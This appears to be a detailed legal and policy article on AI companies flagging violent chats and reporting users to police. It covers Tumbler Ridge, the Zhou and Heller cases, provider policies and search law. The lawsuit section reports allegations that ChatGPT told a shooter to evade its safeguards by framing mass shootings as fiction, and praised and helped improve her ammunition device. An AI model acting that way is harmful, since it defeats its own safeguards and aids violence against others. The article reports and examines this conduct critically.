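On 28 April OpenAI published *Our commitment to community safety*, which describes how an automated flag can lead to a police report. The table compares each stage with what happened to Van Rootselaar's first account, although the procedure may have been different in June 2025.

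| Stage | What OpenAI says it does | Van Rootselaar's first account |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Software looks for signs of rule-breaking in what users write and how they behave | The software flagged it |
| Human review | A trained reviewer reads the conversation in context, then dismisses the flag, acts on it or escalates it | Staff found a violation |
| Ban | OpenAI closes the account and the user's other accounts, and tries to stop new ones | OpenAI banned it but missed her second account |
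| In-depth investigation | Staff assess the level of risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases | About a dozen employees debated telling the police |
| Referral | OpenAI notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk of harm to others | OpenAI did not notify them |

OpenAI decides separately whether to ban a user and whether to refer them to the police. Reviewers can ban someone as soon as they find a serious breach of the rules, but OpenAI investigates only a "limited subset" of cases in depth. A user who enjoys writing about massacres might therefore lose their account without anyone considering whether to call the police.

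OpenAI's wording became firmer between August, when it said that it "may refer" a case that met its test, and April, when it said "we notify law enforcement". OpenAI also dropped the requirement that the threatened harm be serious and physical, which makes its published test broader than the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act. That exception requires danger of death or serious physical injury. If the Act applies to ChatGPT, OpenAI still has to meet this narrower standard before it volunteers a conversation to an American police force under the exception.

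OpenAI has not published the structured criteria. Cheon and colleagues had three evaluators read 27 public documents from six American AI companies, including OpenAI, and no company disclosed which facts decide a referral. Users know that OpenAI looks for an imminent and credible risk, but they can't tell whether a violent short story, a threat made in anger or a question about a local school would count as one.

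The word "imminent" is particularly hard to interpret after Tumbler Ridge. The attack came eight months after the ban, so it was not imminent in any ordinary sense in June 2025, but OpenAI says it would refer the same account today. Either reviewers now treat an attack as possibly imminent when they don't know its date, or the word limits referrals much less than it appears to.

### Detection, the threshold and hindsight

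OpenAI's software flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations and sent them to reviewers who took them seriously. More sensitive software would have made no difference at that point, because the reviewers were already looking at the account. The failure came afterwards, when staff judged the conversations by whether they showed a plan and then relied on a ban to deal with someone who might be dangerous.

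A ban can make a dangerous user harder to watch. It ends the conversations that worried the reviewers, and the user learns that the company has noticed. The user can then open another account, move to another company's chatbot or run a model at home. In Van Rootselaar's case, OpenAI had to connect the two accounts to see that a person it had banned over violence was back. Reviewers looking only at the second account would have had much less reason for concern.

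OpenAI's defenders can reply that the decision looks obvious only in hindsight. People write about shootings for fiction, out of anger or to shock a chatbot, and almost none of them shoot anyone. The reviewers in June 2025 could not tell which account belonged to someone who would.

Suppose a provider bans 5,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of their owners will later attack somebody. Under a strict test, reviewers refer 20 accounts to the police, including one of the five. Under a looser test, they refer 500, including four of the five. With the looser test, they refer three more attackers, but also 477 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or 159 for each additional attacker.

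Those figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones. Many people would accept 159 short visits from a police officer to stop a school shooting. They might accept fewer if some visits ended in an arrest or a violent confrontation. A police force that receives hundreds of weak reports may also give too little attention to the strong one. A study of child-abuse reporting that Cheon and colleagues cite found similar problems, with poor reports and overloaded investigators. Even when an attacker is found early, the police may be unable to act, because someone who has only described a shooting to a chatbot may have committed no crime.

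The argument from hindsight has limits, however. About a dozen employees debated Van Rootselaar's account, so it should be compared with other accounts that caused a similar debate, rather than with the thousands that a reviewer glanced at and closed. If OpenAI had 20 debated cases in a year, it could easily have referred them all, whereas referring 2,000 would have put a serious burden on the police and on users' privacy. OpenAI should know the number, and publishing it would support its defence more than any general point about hindsight.

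OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account is weaker evidence of a mistake than it seems. O'Leary wrote it 16 days after the shooting, under pressure from ministers, and hindsight could have influenced her colleagues as much as anyone else. But this does not excuse OpenAI's failure to spot the second account. The company had already decided that this user should not be on ChatGPT, and keeping her off did not require predicting what she would do.

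### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

By the time Altman apologized, the family of a girl badly injured in the attack had sued OpenAI for negligence. Another 30 suits followed in September 2026 (paNOW, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). Eby blamed OpenAI for them, saying it had walked away from mediation (CP24, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then filed its own suit in San Francisco. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." By mid-November OpenAI faced 41 suits.

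OpenAI first tried to move the cases to Canada. It argued that they concern British Columbia's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California. They also say some families could recover very little under British Columbia's wrongful death rules.

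On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, mainly arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone. In American law, people generally have no duty to protect strangers from a third person's violence. California made an exception for therapists in *Tarasoff* (1976), which requires them to use reasonable care to protect an intended victim when a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (McIntyre 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

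That reply is correct, but it does not fully answer Stacey, because a court could extend the reasoning behind *Tarasoff* to a company that invites people to confide in its product and has staff who read what they write. A better argument for OpenAI is that the therapist's duty protects identifiable victims. If Van Rootselaar never named a person or a school in the conversations that staff reviewed, a therapist who heard the same things might not have had a duty to warn anyone either.

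OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. Amazon made a related argument about Alexa in the Bates case, though it was resisting a warrant rather than a claim for damages. OpenAI's argument could help it against allegations about what ChatGPT told the shooter. It is much less relevant to the allegation that employees should have called the police, because a ruling that they had to do so would not restrict anything ChatGPT says.

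The plaintiffs also have to prove that a report would have prevented the deaths. Police who received one in June 2025 might have interviewed Van Rootselaar, looked for guns in the house, or filed the report and done nothing. They would have had eight months to act before the shooting, but they might also have dropped the matter in that time.

### How flags and review notes become evidence

A provider's monitoring produces records that support several parts of a negligence claim against it. The flag shows when the company received a warning. A reviewer's note shows how staff understood the warning, and a recommendation to call the police shows that they knew of another option. The ban shows that the company thought the conduct serious enough to act on. Without these records, OpenAI could say that it had not noticed one conversation among the chats of hundreds of millions of users.

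Plaintiffs can demand such records during discovery and question the people who wrote them. The hearsay rule is unlikely to keep the records from a jury, because US federal courts treat an employee's statement about their own work as the employer's statement. Messages asking the company's lawyers for legal advice may be privileged, but a safety reviewer's ordinary notes generally are not.

Changes made after an accident get more protection. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents plaintiffs from using a later improvement to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise avoid fixing problems. OpenAI could invoke it for anything it changed after 10 February. But the rule covers only measures taken after the injury, so it may not cover the looser referral criteria if OpenAI adopted them in 2025. A jury could then hear that the company had concluded its old test was too strict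 before anyone died.

OpenAI has also used the shooter's conversations in its defence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post that relies partly on TechCrunch, the company told the court that ChatGPT had refused her more than 1,800 times and had urged her over 500 times to get professional help. It accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It also said she complained about updates in autumn 2025 and threatened to switch to another AI model, after which her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90 percent.

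The refusals suggest that ChatGPT often behaved as OpenAI intended. But they also mean that it detected forbidden requests from the same person about 1,800 times, and plaintiffs can ask why this did not prompt another human review. The answer depends on what she asked for, since a chatbot may refuse to write a sexual or gory story that poses no threat to anyone. Her complaint about the autumn updates also shows that she was still using ChatGPT months after the ban.

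Other reported exchanges are worse for the company. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two articles in the magazine Mother Jones. One reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. The other, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT praised a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made as "super cute" and suggested ways to improve it.

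OpenAI tried to keep the conversations sealed. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused a blanket seal, partly because much of the material was already public. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. Corley let the parties black out some names and the instructions for making explosives and other weapons, but she refused to remove sexual content, because ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the cases.

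CP24's headline is slightly overstated. Corley ordered the parties to file their complaints and briefs publicly on 8 December, and those documents draw on the conversations. Bot Mutiny reports that the complete logs, attached to the province's complaint, are still subject to a further request to seal them.

Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding only whether OpenAI had given good enough reasons for secrecy, so her finding does not settle whether the Act covers chatbots. If a later court holds that it does not, OpenAI could no longer cite the Act as a reason for withholding chats from people who sue.

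The court has not yet decided whether the cases belong in California or whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

### Florida's criminal inquiry

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is trying to hold OpenAI criminally responsible for the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. His prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in spring 2026 after an initial review of Phoenix Ikner's chat logs. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

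The inquiry relies on a Florida law under which someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Aiding a crime ordinarily requires an intention to help it happen. No criminal court has recognised such an intention in software, so prosecutors would probably need evidence of what people at OpenAI knew or decided. That evidence is much harder to find here than in the Tumbler Ridge cases. OpenAI says it identified the suspect's account after learning of the shooting, and Uthmeier's announcement does not allege that any employee had read the conversations beforehand.

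The subpoena sought information about the company's staff and rules:

- all policies and internal training materials from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026 on threats to others, threats of self-harm, and cooperation with police, including the reporting of past, present or future crimes, with the dates of any changes
- charts of OpenAI's leadership and lists of the employees who worked on ChatGPT, for three dates ending with the day of the shooting
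- everything the company had said publicly about the shooting

Prosecutors could use the lists to decide whom to question. The period for the policies runs for a year after the Florida shooting and includes the date of OpenAI's letter to Solomon. Prosecutors could therefore compare the rules in force when Ikner was using ChatGPT with the looser ones that followed.

Victims have sued as well. A wounded student alleges that ChatGPT helped plan the shooting for nearly a year and advised on the best times and on how to attract media coverage, according to Mealey's *Injured Woman Claims ChatGPT Helped Plan Florida State Shooting* (2026). Another survivor, Reese Gourley, sued in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). These are allegations, and Ikner has pleaded not guilty.

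Uthmeier also filed a civil case on 1 June (WFSU News, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026). His investigation was still under way in early September, when he called for new criminal penalties for chatbot companies that help people commit crimes (Rohrer, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*, 2026). Later that month he asked the judge in the civil case to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds further safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). Such an order would affect far more than how OpenAI handles threats, while the policies his office subpoenaed are directly relevant to whether OpenAI should have reported a user to the police.

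## May to October 2026: arrests that began with a provider's report

In May 2026, weeks after Uthmeier demanded OpenAI's rules on reporting users, a report from the company led police to a Florida man who was already harassing someone. Four months later, Anthropic reported a Florida woman. The case against her rests on two messages she typed to Claude.

### Darren Zhou and OpenAI's warning to the FBI

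Darren Zhou, 25, was a financial analyst at Goldman Sachs in West Palm Beach. His girlfriend of six months left him in March, and he began writing to ChatGPT about her. Lopez (2026) reported in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* that he moved quickly from discussing the break-up to making threats. He wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. He also described waiting for her with flowers in her gym's car park, and shooting her and then himself if she turned him down.

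OpenAI's software flagged Zhou's messages, and the company reported him to the FBI after its staff reviewed them. The arrest affidavit calls this report an emergency warning, according to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia*, a story from the Spanish news agency EFE. OpenAI warned that Zhou had described a plan for a murder and suicide and was tracking the woman's schedule to find her. The affidavit's reference to an emergency suggests that the company relied on the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act.

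The FBI passed the material to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office about six days before deputies arrested Zhou on 29 May, according to *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In between, officers visited the woman to check that she was safe, according to a second 凤凰网 article, *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which cites USA Today. The woman, who was 21, had blocked Zhou repeatedly, but he kept contacting her from app-generated numbers and once sent her only the name of the place where she was. Detectives matched screenshots she had saved to the chat logs and concluded that he was a credible threat.

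She told investigators that she was afraid of Zhou but had not reported him, because she still had feelings for him and hoped he would go no further. This is the best argument for OpenAI's decision, since the police might otherwise have heard of him only after an attack. But once officers had spoken to her, they had strong evidence of stalking that did not depend on the chats.

The logs covered two months and included Zhou's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, according to a Palm Beach Post report quoted in Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*. The deputy who read them saw a pattern of "rehearsal and planning". That may well be right, but a reader without the replies can't tell whether Zhou volunteered the details or gave them in answer to questions, or whether ChatGPT had urged him to get help. It is also unclear whether OpenAI sent everything he wrote in those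 two months or, as the emergency exception requires, only the messages that related to the danger.

Zhou told ChatGPT that he had bought an AR-15-style rifle, a Glock pistol and a shotgun. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that his lawyer said he owned no guns. Accounts also differ on whether he sent the woman photographs of weapons, as Lopez reports, or only told ChatGPT that he had, as Berrien reports. If the lawyer is right, one of the most alarming details in the log was false, but OpenAI's reviewers had no way to check it and could hardly have ignored it.

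Prosecutors charged Zhou with three felonies that together carried up to 25 years in prison. In August he pleaded guilty to all three. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026) lists them as aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill or injure someone, and unlawfully using a communications device. Under the plea deal, Judge Scott Suskauer did not enter a formal conviction and gave him eight years of probation. Zhou must wear an ankle monitor for the first two years and may not contact the woman or possess weapons. The judge said he accepted the deal only because she had agreed to it.

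### Carli Heller's two messages to Claude

The second case began about six weeks later. According to the arrest report described in TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary*, Carli Heller, of Bonita Springs, wrote to Claude on 26 September that she would attack the sheriff's office. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Kresak, 2026) quotes her as saying that she would shoot it up right then. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun.

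*‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages and passed them to human reviewers because of their severity. The reviewers reported them to law enforcement, and deputies detained Heller at her home without incident. She later said that she uses AI like a "diary", according to the Lee County sheriff, Carmine Marceno.

All of this comes from the sheriff's office. Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) reported it, so the only public description of how the company found the messages is second-hand. The office also investigated an alleged threat against itself. That is hard to avoid when someone threatens the local police, but it makes an independent review of the messages more important.

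Prosecutors filed the charge on 30 September, four days after the first message. It is a second-degree felony (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*), which in Florida can bring up to 15 years in prison. The court appointed a public defender and set Heller's arraignment, the hearing where a defendant enters a plea, for 2 November. News outlets do not appear to have reported its outcome.

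Her remark about a diary could help or hurt her. It suggests that she wasn't trying to threaten the deputies, since people don't normally write in a diary to frighten anyone. But people do sometimes write down what they really intend to do. The remark is better evidence about whom she was writing for than about what she planned, and Florida charged her with making a threat, not with preparing an attack.

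### Conduct outside the chat

The police could check Zhou's conduct by asking a named woman whether he was harassing her, looking at her phone, and comparing dates. Even if he had never meant to kill her, he had been stalking her for weeks.

Constantin does not report that Heller visited the building, messaged the sheriff's office or took any step towards an attack, apart from getting the gun she said she had. If deputies found a recently bought gun at her home, the second message would look much more serious. If they found none, she may have made it up, as Zhou's lawyer says Zhou did.

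Yet Heller's messages were unusually specific. According to Kresak, she named a target, a weapon and a time in two sentences. OpenAI used to look for such details before calling the police, and it loosened its test because a dangerous person may not mention them. Heller's case raises the opposite problem, that an angry person can mention all of them without having planned anything. The time she gave had also passed by the next day, apparently without an attack.

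A provider can't see what its users do elsewhere, so it will often have to decide on words alone. The police can find out more before they arrest someone, and they have options short of arrest. They can visit the person, ask about guns and talk to relatives. In Florida, they can also ask a judge for a risk protection order, which temporarily takes guns away from a dangerous person without a criminal charge.

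OpenAI's reports have also led to action abroad. According to Lopez, in June 2026 OpenAI told the FBI about a man in Brazil who was planning to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support, and police arrested him. A report like this passes through at least two countries' authorities before anyone reaches the child, so a provider that waits until it is certain of the danger may act too late. A user's words may also reach police in a country whose laws on threats the provider's reviewers know little about.

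A 13-year-old boy's arrest in Florida in 2025 is sometimes told alongside these cases, but the report came from his school's monitoring software rather than the chatbot's provider. The boy asked ChatGPT how to kill his friend in the middle of class, and Gaggle, a program that monitors pupils' activity on school accounts and devices, flagged the question. He told officers that he had been trolling his friend. OpenAI's threshold made no difference in his case because the school was also monitoring the conversation. Pupils and employees who use a school's or employer's account or computer may be monitored by both its owner and the AI provider, each with its own rules about calling the police.

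### Whether words typed only to an AI are a threat

Prosecutors charged Heller under Florida Statute 836.10, which makes it a crime to send, post or transmit a written threat to kill or injure someone, or to carry out a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. The threat must be sent or posted "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person" (statute quoted in WINK News, *Felony or free speech*, 2022). That wording is broad enough to cover a public post that the threatened person never sees, but it is much less clear that it covers a message to a chatbot.

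Claude is not a person, so prosecutors need a human reader. In *She used Claude as a diary*, the blogger slabb argues that Anthropic's review process provided one. The statutory test is whether another person *may* view the message, and Anthropic's staff may view flagged conversations, as they did in this case. Heller also transmitted her words in the ordinary sense, because they went from her device to a company's computers.

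On that reading, whether someone has committed a felony depends on how the software was built. Suppose four people write that they are going to shoot up the sheriff's office. One writes it on paper and puts it in a drawer, one types it to a model running on their own laptop, one types it in the WhatsApp mode whose contents Meta can't read, and one types it to Claude. Only the last has sent a threat that another person may view, although all four may have felt the same anger and expected the same privacy. The reading could also cover a private note in an online document if the company storing the document can open it.

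The argument is also somewhat circular. Anthropic's staff could read Heller's messages because the company looks for threats, and her messages would count as a threat because the staff could read them. A court could avoid this result by reading the statute to cover only messages meant for a human audience, or at least likely to reach one. Courts often choose the narrower reading when a criminal statute is ambiguous.

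The defence also has a First Amendment argument. States may punish "true threats", which the Supreme Court described in *Virginia v. Black* (2003) as statements meant to communicate a serious intention to commit violence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court added that prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker was aware that others could regard the statements as threatening violence and made them anyway. The defence can argue that someone who thinks no person will read a message is unlikely to be aware of how readers will take it.

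Prosecutors could point to Anthropic's privacy policy. According to Constantin, the policy in force since 10 September said the company may share data with law enforcement to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". A user who had read that would know that a conversation might reach the police. But *Counterman* concerns what the defendant was actually aware of, and many people never read such policies. Evidence that Heller knew about the monitoring, such as an earlier warning from Anthropic or a message in which she mentioned it, would help the prosecution far more than the policy.

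Prosecutors can cite the privilege ruling by Rakoff, who treated typing into Claude as telling a third party, and defendants can cite the one by Patti, who called chatbots tools and not persons. But neither judge was interpreting a law on threats. The facts that defeat a claim of confidentiality also differ from those that make someone guilty of a crime, because a person can be careless about privacy without meaning to address anyone.

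One of Zhou's three charges was for written threats, and he had threatened his former girlfriend in texts that she read. Because he pleaded guilty, no judge had to decide whether his messages to ChatGPT would have been enough for that charge without the texts.

Florida's statute was controversial before chatbots were involved. In 2022, all three legal experts consulted by WINK News said it was poorly written and lacked elements that protect constitutional rights. They were discussing the arrest of a boy, Daniel Marquez, by the Lee County Sheriff's Office, the same office that arrested Heller. It had already used the statute readily, arresting more than 50 other children under it since 2016.

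Under a proposal by Cheon and colleagues, a provider could still report a dangerous conversation, and police could still act to protect people from violence. But prosecutors would need a judge's approval before using the conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. The judge could ask whether the report was justified and whether the user had done anything beyond typing. The proposal is based on a federal rule that generally keeps patients' addiction-treatment records out of criminal cases against them.

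Under this proposal, prosecutors could have charged Zhou with stalking as usual, because the chats were evidence of a different crime. Heller's charge would have needed the extra approval. The proposal would reduce safety only slightly, since deputies could still have gone to Heller's home on the day they received the report. It would need legislation, because a provider can't control how prosecutors use a conversation once the police have it.

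### What six companies say about reporting users

Cheon and colleagues proposed this as one of eight criteria for judging when a provider should report a private conversation. They started from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information remains subject to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. On this view, a doctor can properly pass a patient's words to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Each time a conversation passes to someone new or is used for a new purpose, the company or agency responsible has to justify the change.

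To decide what could justify a report to the police, the researchers borrowed from American rules on medical privacy, stored communications and psychotherapists' duties. They treated four of the eight criteria as essential:

- The danger must be serious harm to life or physical safety.
- A human must decide, from facts in the conversation, and the company must have published what kinds of facts count.
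- The company must hand over only what is necessary and disclose what types of information that includes.
- It must tell users in advance how it detects, reviews and reports conversations.

The researchers recommended that, unless a narrow, published exception covers the case, the harm should also be imminent and it should be possible to identify the person, place or group at risk. They also recommended keeping self-harm cases away from the police and controlling the later use of a conversation for punishment. They thought companies should tell the user about a report once the danger had passed, but did not consider this essential.

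In October 2026 they collected policies, terms and safety notices from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and analysed 27 of them. The table summarises their findings on the grounds for a report and who decides.

| Company | Grounds for disclosing a conversation | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others; its privacy policy also allows sharing to protect safety, rights or property, or over violations of law | Trained staff, after an automated flag |
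| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury, and crimes against the company, its employees or customers; another provision covers public safety and its own rights and property | No stated role for a human reviewer |
| Meta | Seven situations, including emergencies, fraud prevention, and protection of rights and property | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Anthropic, at its sole discretion |
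| xAI | Personal safety, rights and property | Not stated |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Not stated |

The researchers found that, of the six companies, only OpenAI limited its reports to imminent physical danger, but this finding depends on how they read its documents. They took "harm to others" in OpenAI's April notice to mean physical harm because the notice concerns planned violence. They also assumed that the notice overrides the broader sharing clause in OpenAI's privacy policy, although OpenAI does not say so. If the privacy policy overrides the notice instead, none of the six companies has narrowed its power to report.

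The broad clauses can cover conversations that are clearly not emergencies. For example, Anthropic's terms could allow it to report a threat to smash car windows, because the threat concerns serious harm to property. If the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots, its emergency exception would not cover that conversation, so Anthropic would need another legal ground for the report.

None of the six companies published which facts would lead it to make a report, or required an identifiable target. None promised to tell the user afterwards, although five promise in principle to tell users when a government asks for their data. Google and Meta also promise to notify users of emergency requests once the reason for delay has gone. They could do the same for their own reports, so the danger of alerting a suspect too early does not explain why they make no such promise.

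Companies may handle reports more carefully than their documents require. Anthropic does not promise in its documents that a human will review a conversation before the company reports it, but the investigators in Heller's case said a human team had done so. The study examines only what companies tell the public, and the researchers say internal practice may differ.

The study has other weaknesses. Its three evaluators were all co-authors of the paper and worked from the same instructions. Each judged 48 points, eight for every company, and all three agreed on 41, or 85 percent. They settled the rest by majority. They agreed on every point about imminence, but less often on how serious the harm had to be and what information a company would hand over, so the findings on those subjects are less reliable. High agreement shows that the evaluators applied the criteria consistently, but doesn't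 show that the criteria are right.

The documents from Google, Microsoft and Meta also cover email and social networks, so a clause written for stolen goods or hacked accounts may reveal little about how the company treats a conversation with its assistant. The researchers did not review the version of Grok built into X, and they found no law enforcement policy for xAI, although Pfefferkorn had discussed the company's rules on government demands. They may therefore have missed something relevant. But the main finding does not depend on one company, because the same omissions appear in all six.

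### False alarms among a billion users

Publishing the deciding facts would not make them easy to apply, because people planning violence are a tiny fraction of users. Suppose that a billion people use a chatbot in a year, that 100 of them are planning to kill someone, and that the provider's software detects 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 other users.

That would be extremely accurate software. It would catch 90 of the planners and flag only one in 100,000 of the people who were planning nothing, but among a billion people that is still about 10,000. Fewer than one in every hundred flagged users would be a real planner, even with the software working properly.

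Human review helps a great deal. Suppose reviewers recognise 80 percent of the real planners the software flags and clear 99 percent of the other users it flags. The provider could also raise the software's threshold so that it flags only the most alarming conversations. Suppose it then detects 60 percent of planners and wrongly flags one user in a million.

| Arrangement | Planners reported | Others reported | Share of reports that are correct | Planners missed |
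|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 10 |
| Software and human review | 72 | 100 | 42% | 28 |
| Higher threshold, software alone | 60 | 1,000 | 6% | 40 |
| Higher threshold and human review | 48 | 10 | 83% | 52 |

Adding human review to the original software spares about 9,900 people a report to the police but misses 18 more people planning to kill, a ratio of 550 to one. Also raising the threshold spares only another 90 people and misses 24 more planners, a ratio of less than four to one. On these figures, human review is well worth having, but the higher threshold is much harder to defend. The last row has the highest rate of correct reports, but it misses more than half of the people planning to kill.

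Real reviewers would probably do worse than the last row suggests. Raising the threshold leaves the innocent people whose conversations look most like planning, so clearing 99 percent of them would be difficult. Zhou and Heller both wrote messages that would be flagged at almost any threshold. A reviewer who saw Heller's two sentences would have very little evidence for deciding whether she belonged among the 100 or the 10,000.

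The result also depends on whether the false-alarm rate is measured per user or per message. If the software wrongly flagged one message in 100,000, and the average user sent 1,000 messages a year, it would produce 10 million false alarms a year. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 1,400 people working full time, while the original 10,000 false alarms would take fewer than two. A provider's low advertised error rate is therefore of little use to readers unless they know whether it applies to users or messages.

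Nobody outside the companies can put real numbers in the table, because the providers do not publish how many people they report to the police over threats of violence or how many of those reports prove wrong. Their regular reports count government demands, not reports the providers start themselves, with child abuse the main exception. 凤凰网, relaying USA Today, said in August 2026 that reports started by OpenAI were still rare. According to the URL of a Tom's Hardware article that Constantin links to, Heller's conversation was at least the third to reach police since that month.

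Such counts include only cases that became public, usually because police made an arrest and a journalist saw the paperwork. If officers visit someone, decide that the conversation was a bad joke and leave, the visit may never become public. The known cases therefore probably make providers' judgement look better than it is. They may also omit successes, such as a visit that persuaded someone to give up a plan.

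A provider could publish the number of its reports now. It would need the police to tell it what they found before it could publish how many were wrong, and it would have to decide what counts as wrong. For example, Zhou pleaded guilty to stalking and threatening a real person, but nobody has shown that he would have killed her.

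## 2026: proposed duties to report, and when monitoring becomes a government search

No American law required OpenAI to report Darren Zhou or Anthropic to report Carli Heller. The companies chose to look for threats and to tell the police what they found. Since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, politicians and legal scholars have proposed making such reports a legal duty, so that lawmakers would decide when a provider must call the police instead of leaving the decision to each company. But in the United States, a duty could also lead courts to exclude the evidence, because a company that searches on the government's orders may have to follow the same constitutional rules as the police. Most of the law on this comes from cases about images of child sexual abuse.

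### The private search rule

Under the private search rule, the Fourth Amendment does not apply to a search by a private party unless that party acts as the government's agent. In 1921 the Supreme Court let the government use incriminating papers that a private party had stolen and handed over.

Police can look again at what a private searcher has already seen, but they generally need a warrant to look further. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a package of films went to the wrong recipient, who read the explicit descriptions on the boxes, held some film up to the light and called the FBI. Agents then screened one of the films without a warrant. The Supreme Court found the screening unlawful, and the lead opinion stressed that nobody had previously watched the films. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package and found bags of white powder. The Court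 allowed drug agents to examine the package again without a warrant because they learned nothing the employees couldn't have told them. It also allowed them to test the powder because the test could reveal only whether it was cocaine.

Courts disagree about the exact test for when a private searcher is a government agent. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described a two-part version: whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help the police or serve its own ends. The Supreme Court's leading case is *Skinner* (1989), about drug tests for railway workers. Federal regulations required private railways to carry out some tests and merely allowed others. The government conceded that the compulsory tests made the railways its agents. The Court held that the optional tests did too, because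 of the government's "encouragement, endorsement, and participation", even though the railways had their own reasons for wanting sober staff.

### What AOL and Google had viewed before the police looked

In *Ackerman*, AOL's software calculated a hash for each of the four images attached to a customer's email. One hash matched that of an image AOL employees had previously judged to be child pornography. AOL stopped the email and sent it, unopened, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. An analyst there opened the email, viewed all four images and alerted the police.

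The Tenth Circuit held that the centre counts as part of the government, or at least as its agent. Congress had given it powers that no private citizen has, such as knowingly receiving illegal images, and as much as 75 percent of its budget came from federal funds. The court also held that the analyst had gone further than AOL, because the email could have contained private letters and AOL knew nothing about the other three images. Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion before he joined the Supreme Court, left open whether the result would have been the same if the analyst had opened only the matching image.

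That question came up in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's software had matched all four images that Luke Wilson attached to emails. Nobody at Google or the centre opened them, but a police agent in San Diego did, without a warrant. He described them in his application for a warrant to search Wilson's email account, and then got another warrant for Wilson's home, where officers found a drive with thousands of illegal images. A judge sentenced Wilson to 11 years in prison.

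The Ninth Circuit threw out the evidence and the conviction. Google's report had given the agent only a general category for each image, so he learned a great deal by opening the files. A Google employee had once viewed supposedly identical images in someone else's files, but that did not reduce Wilson's privacy in his own. The court accepted that the agent might have obtained a warrant without opening anything by explaining how Google's screening worked. The San Diego unit has since started getting a warrant first when nobody at the provider has viewed the images. Following the rule may therefore require only an extra warrant application from police.

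Other courts disagree about whether a person must have viewed a file before police can open it without a warrant. Park's *Digital Dog Sniffers* (2025), a law review note, describes the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, as agreeing with the Ninth. A California state court had upheld the same search of Wilson's files, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court has since allowed police to view a video that only Snapchat's software had examined. According to Lexipol, which publishes legal analysis for police, the Wisconsin court thought the software's match gave officers "virtual certainty" about the video's contents.

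Software identifies violent conversations much less reliably than it matches images. A chat that scores 0.93 for violent intent may be a plan, a short story or a bad joke. Even the Wisconsin court's reasoning would therefore give police little basis for reading a flagged chat that no employee had read. If Anthropic's reviewers read Heller's two messages before reporting them, as investigators said, police could read those messages without going further than the company had. Zhou's case is less clear, because OpenAI's staff reviewed his flagged messages but police received two months of his messages. If staff had read only some of these, his lawyers could have compared the rest to the three images that AOL never checked. Human review protects users from mistaken reports, and it also gives prosecutors a much better answer to the objection that police went further than the company.

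### A duty to report without a duty to search

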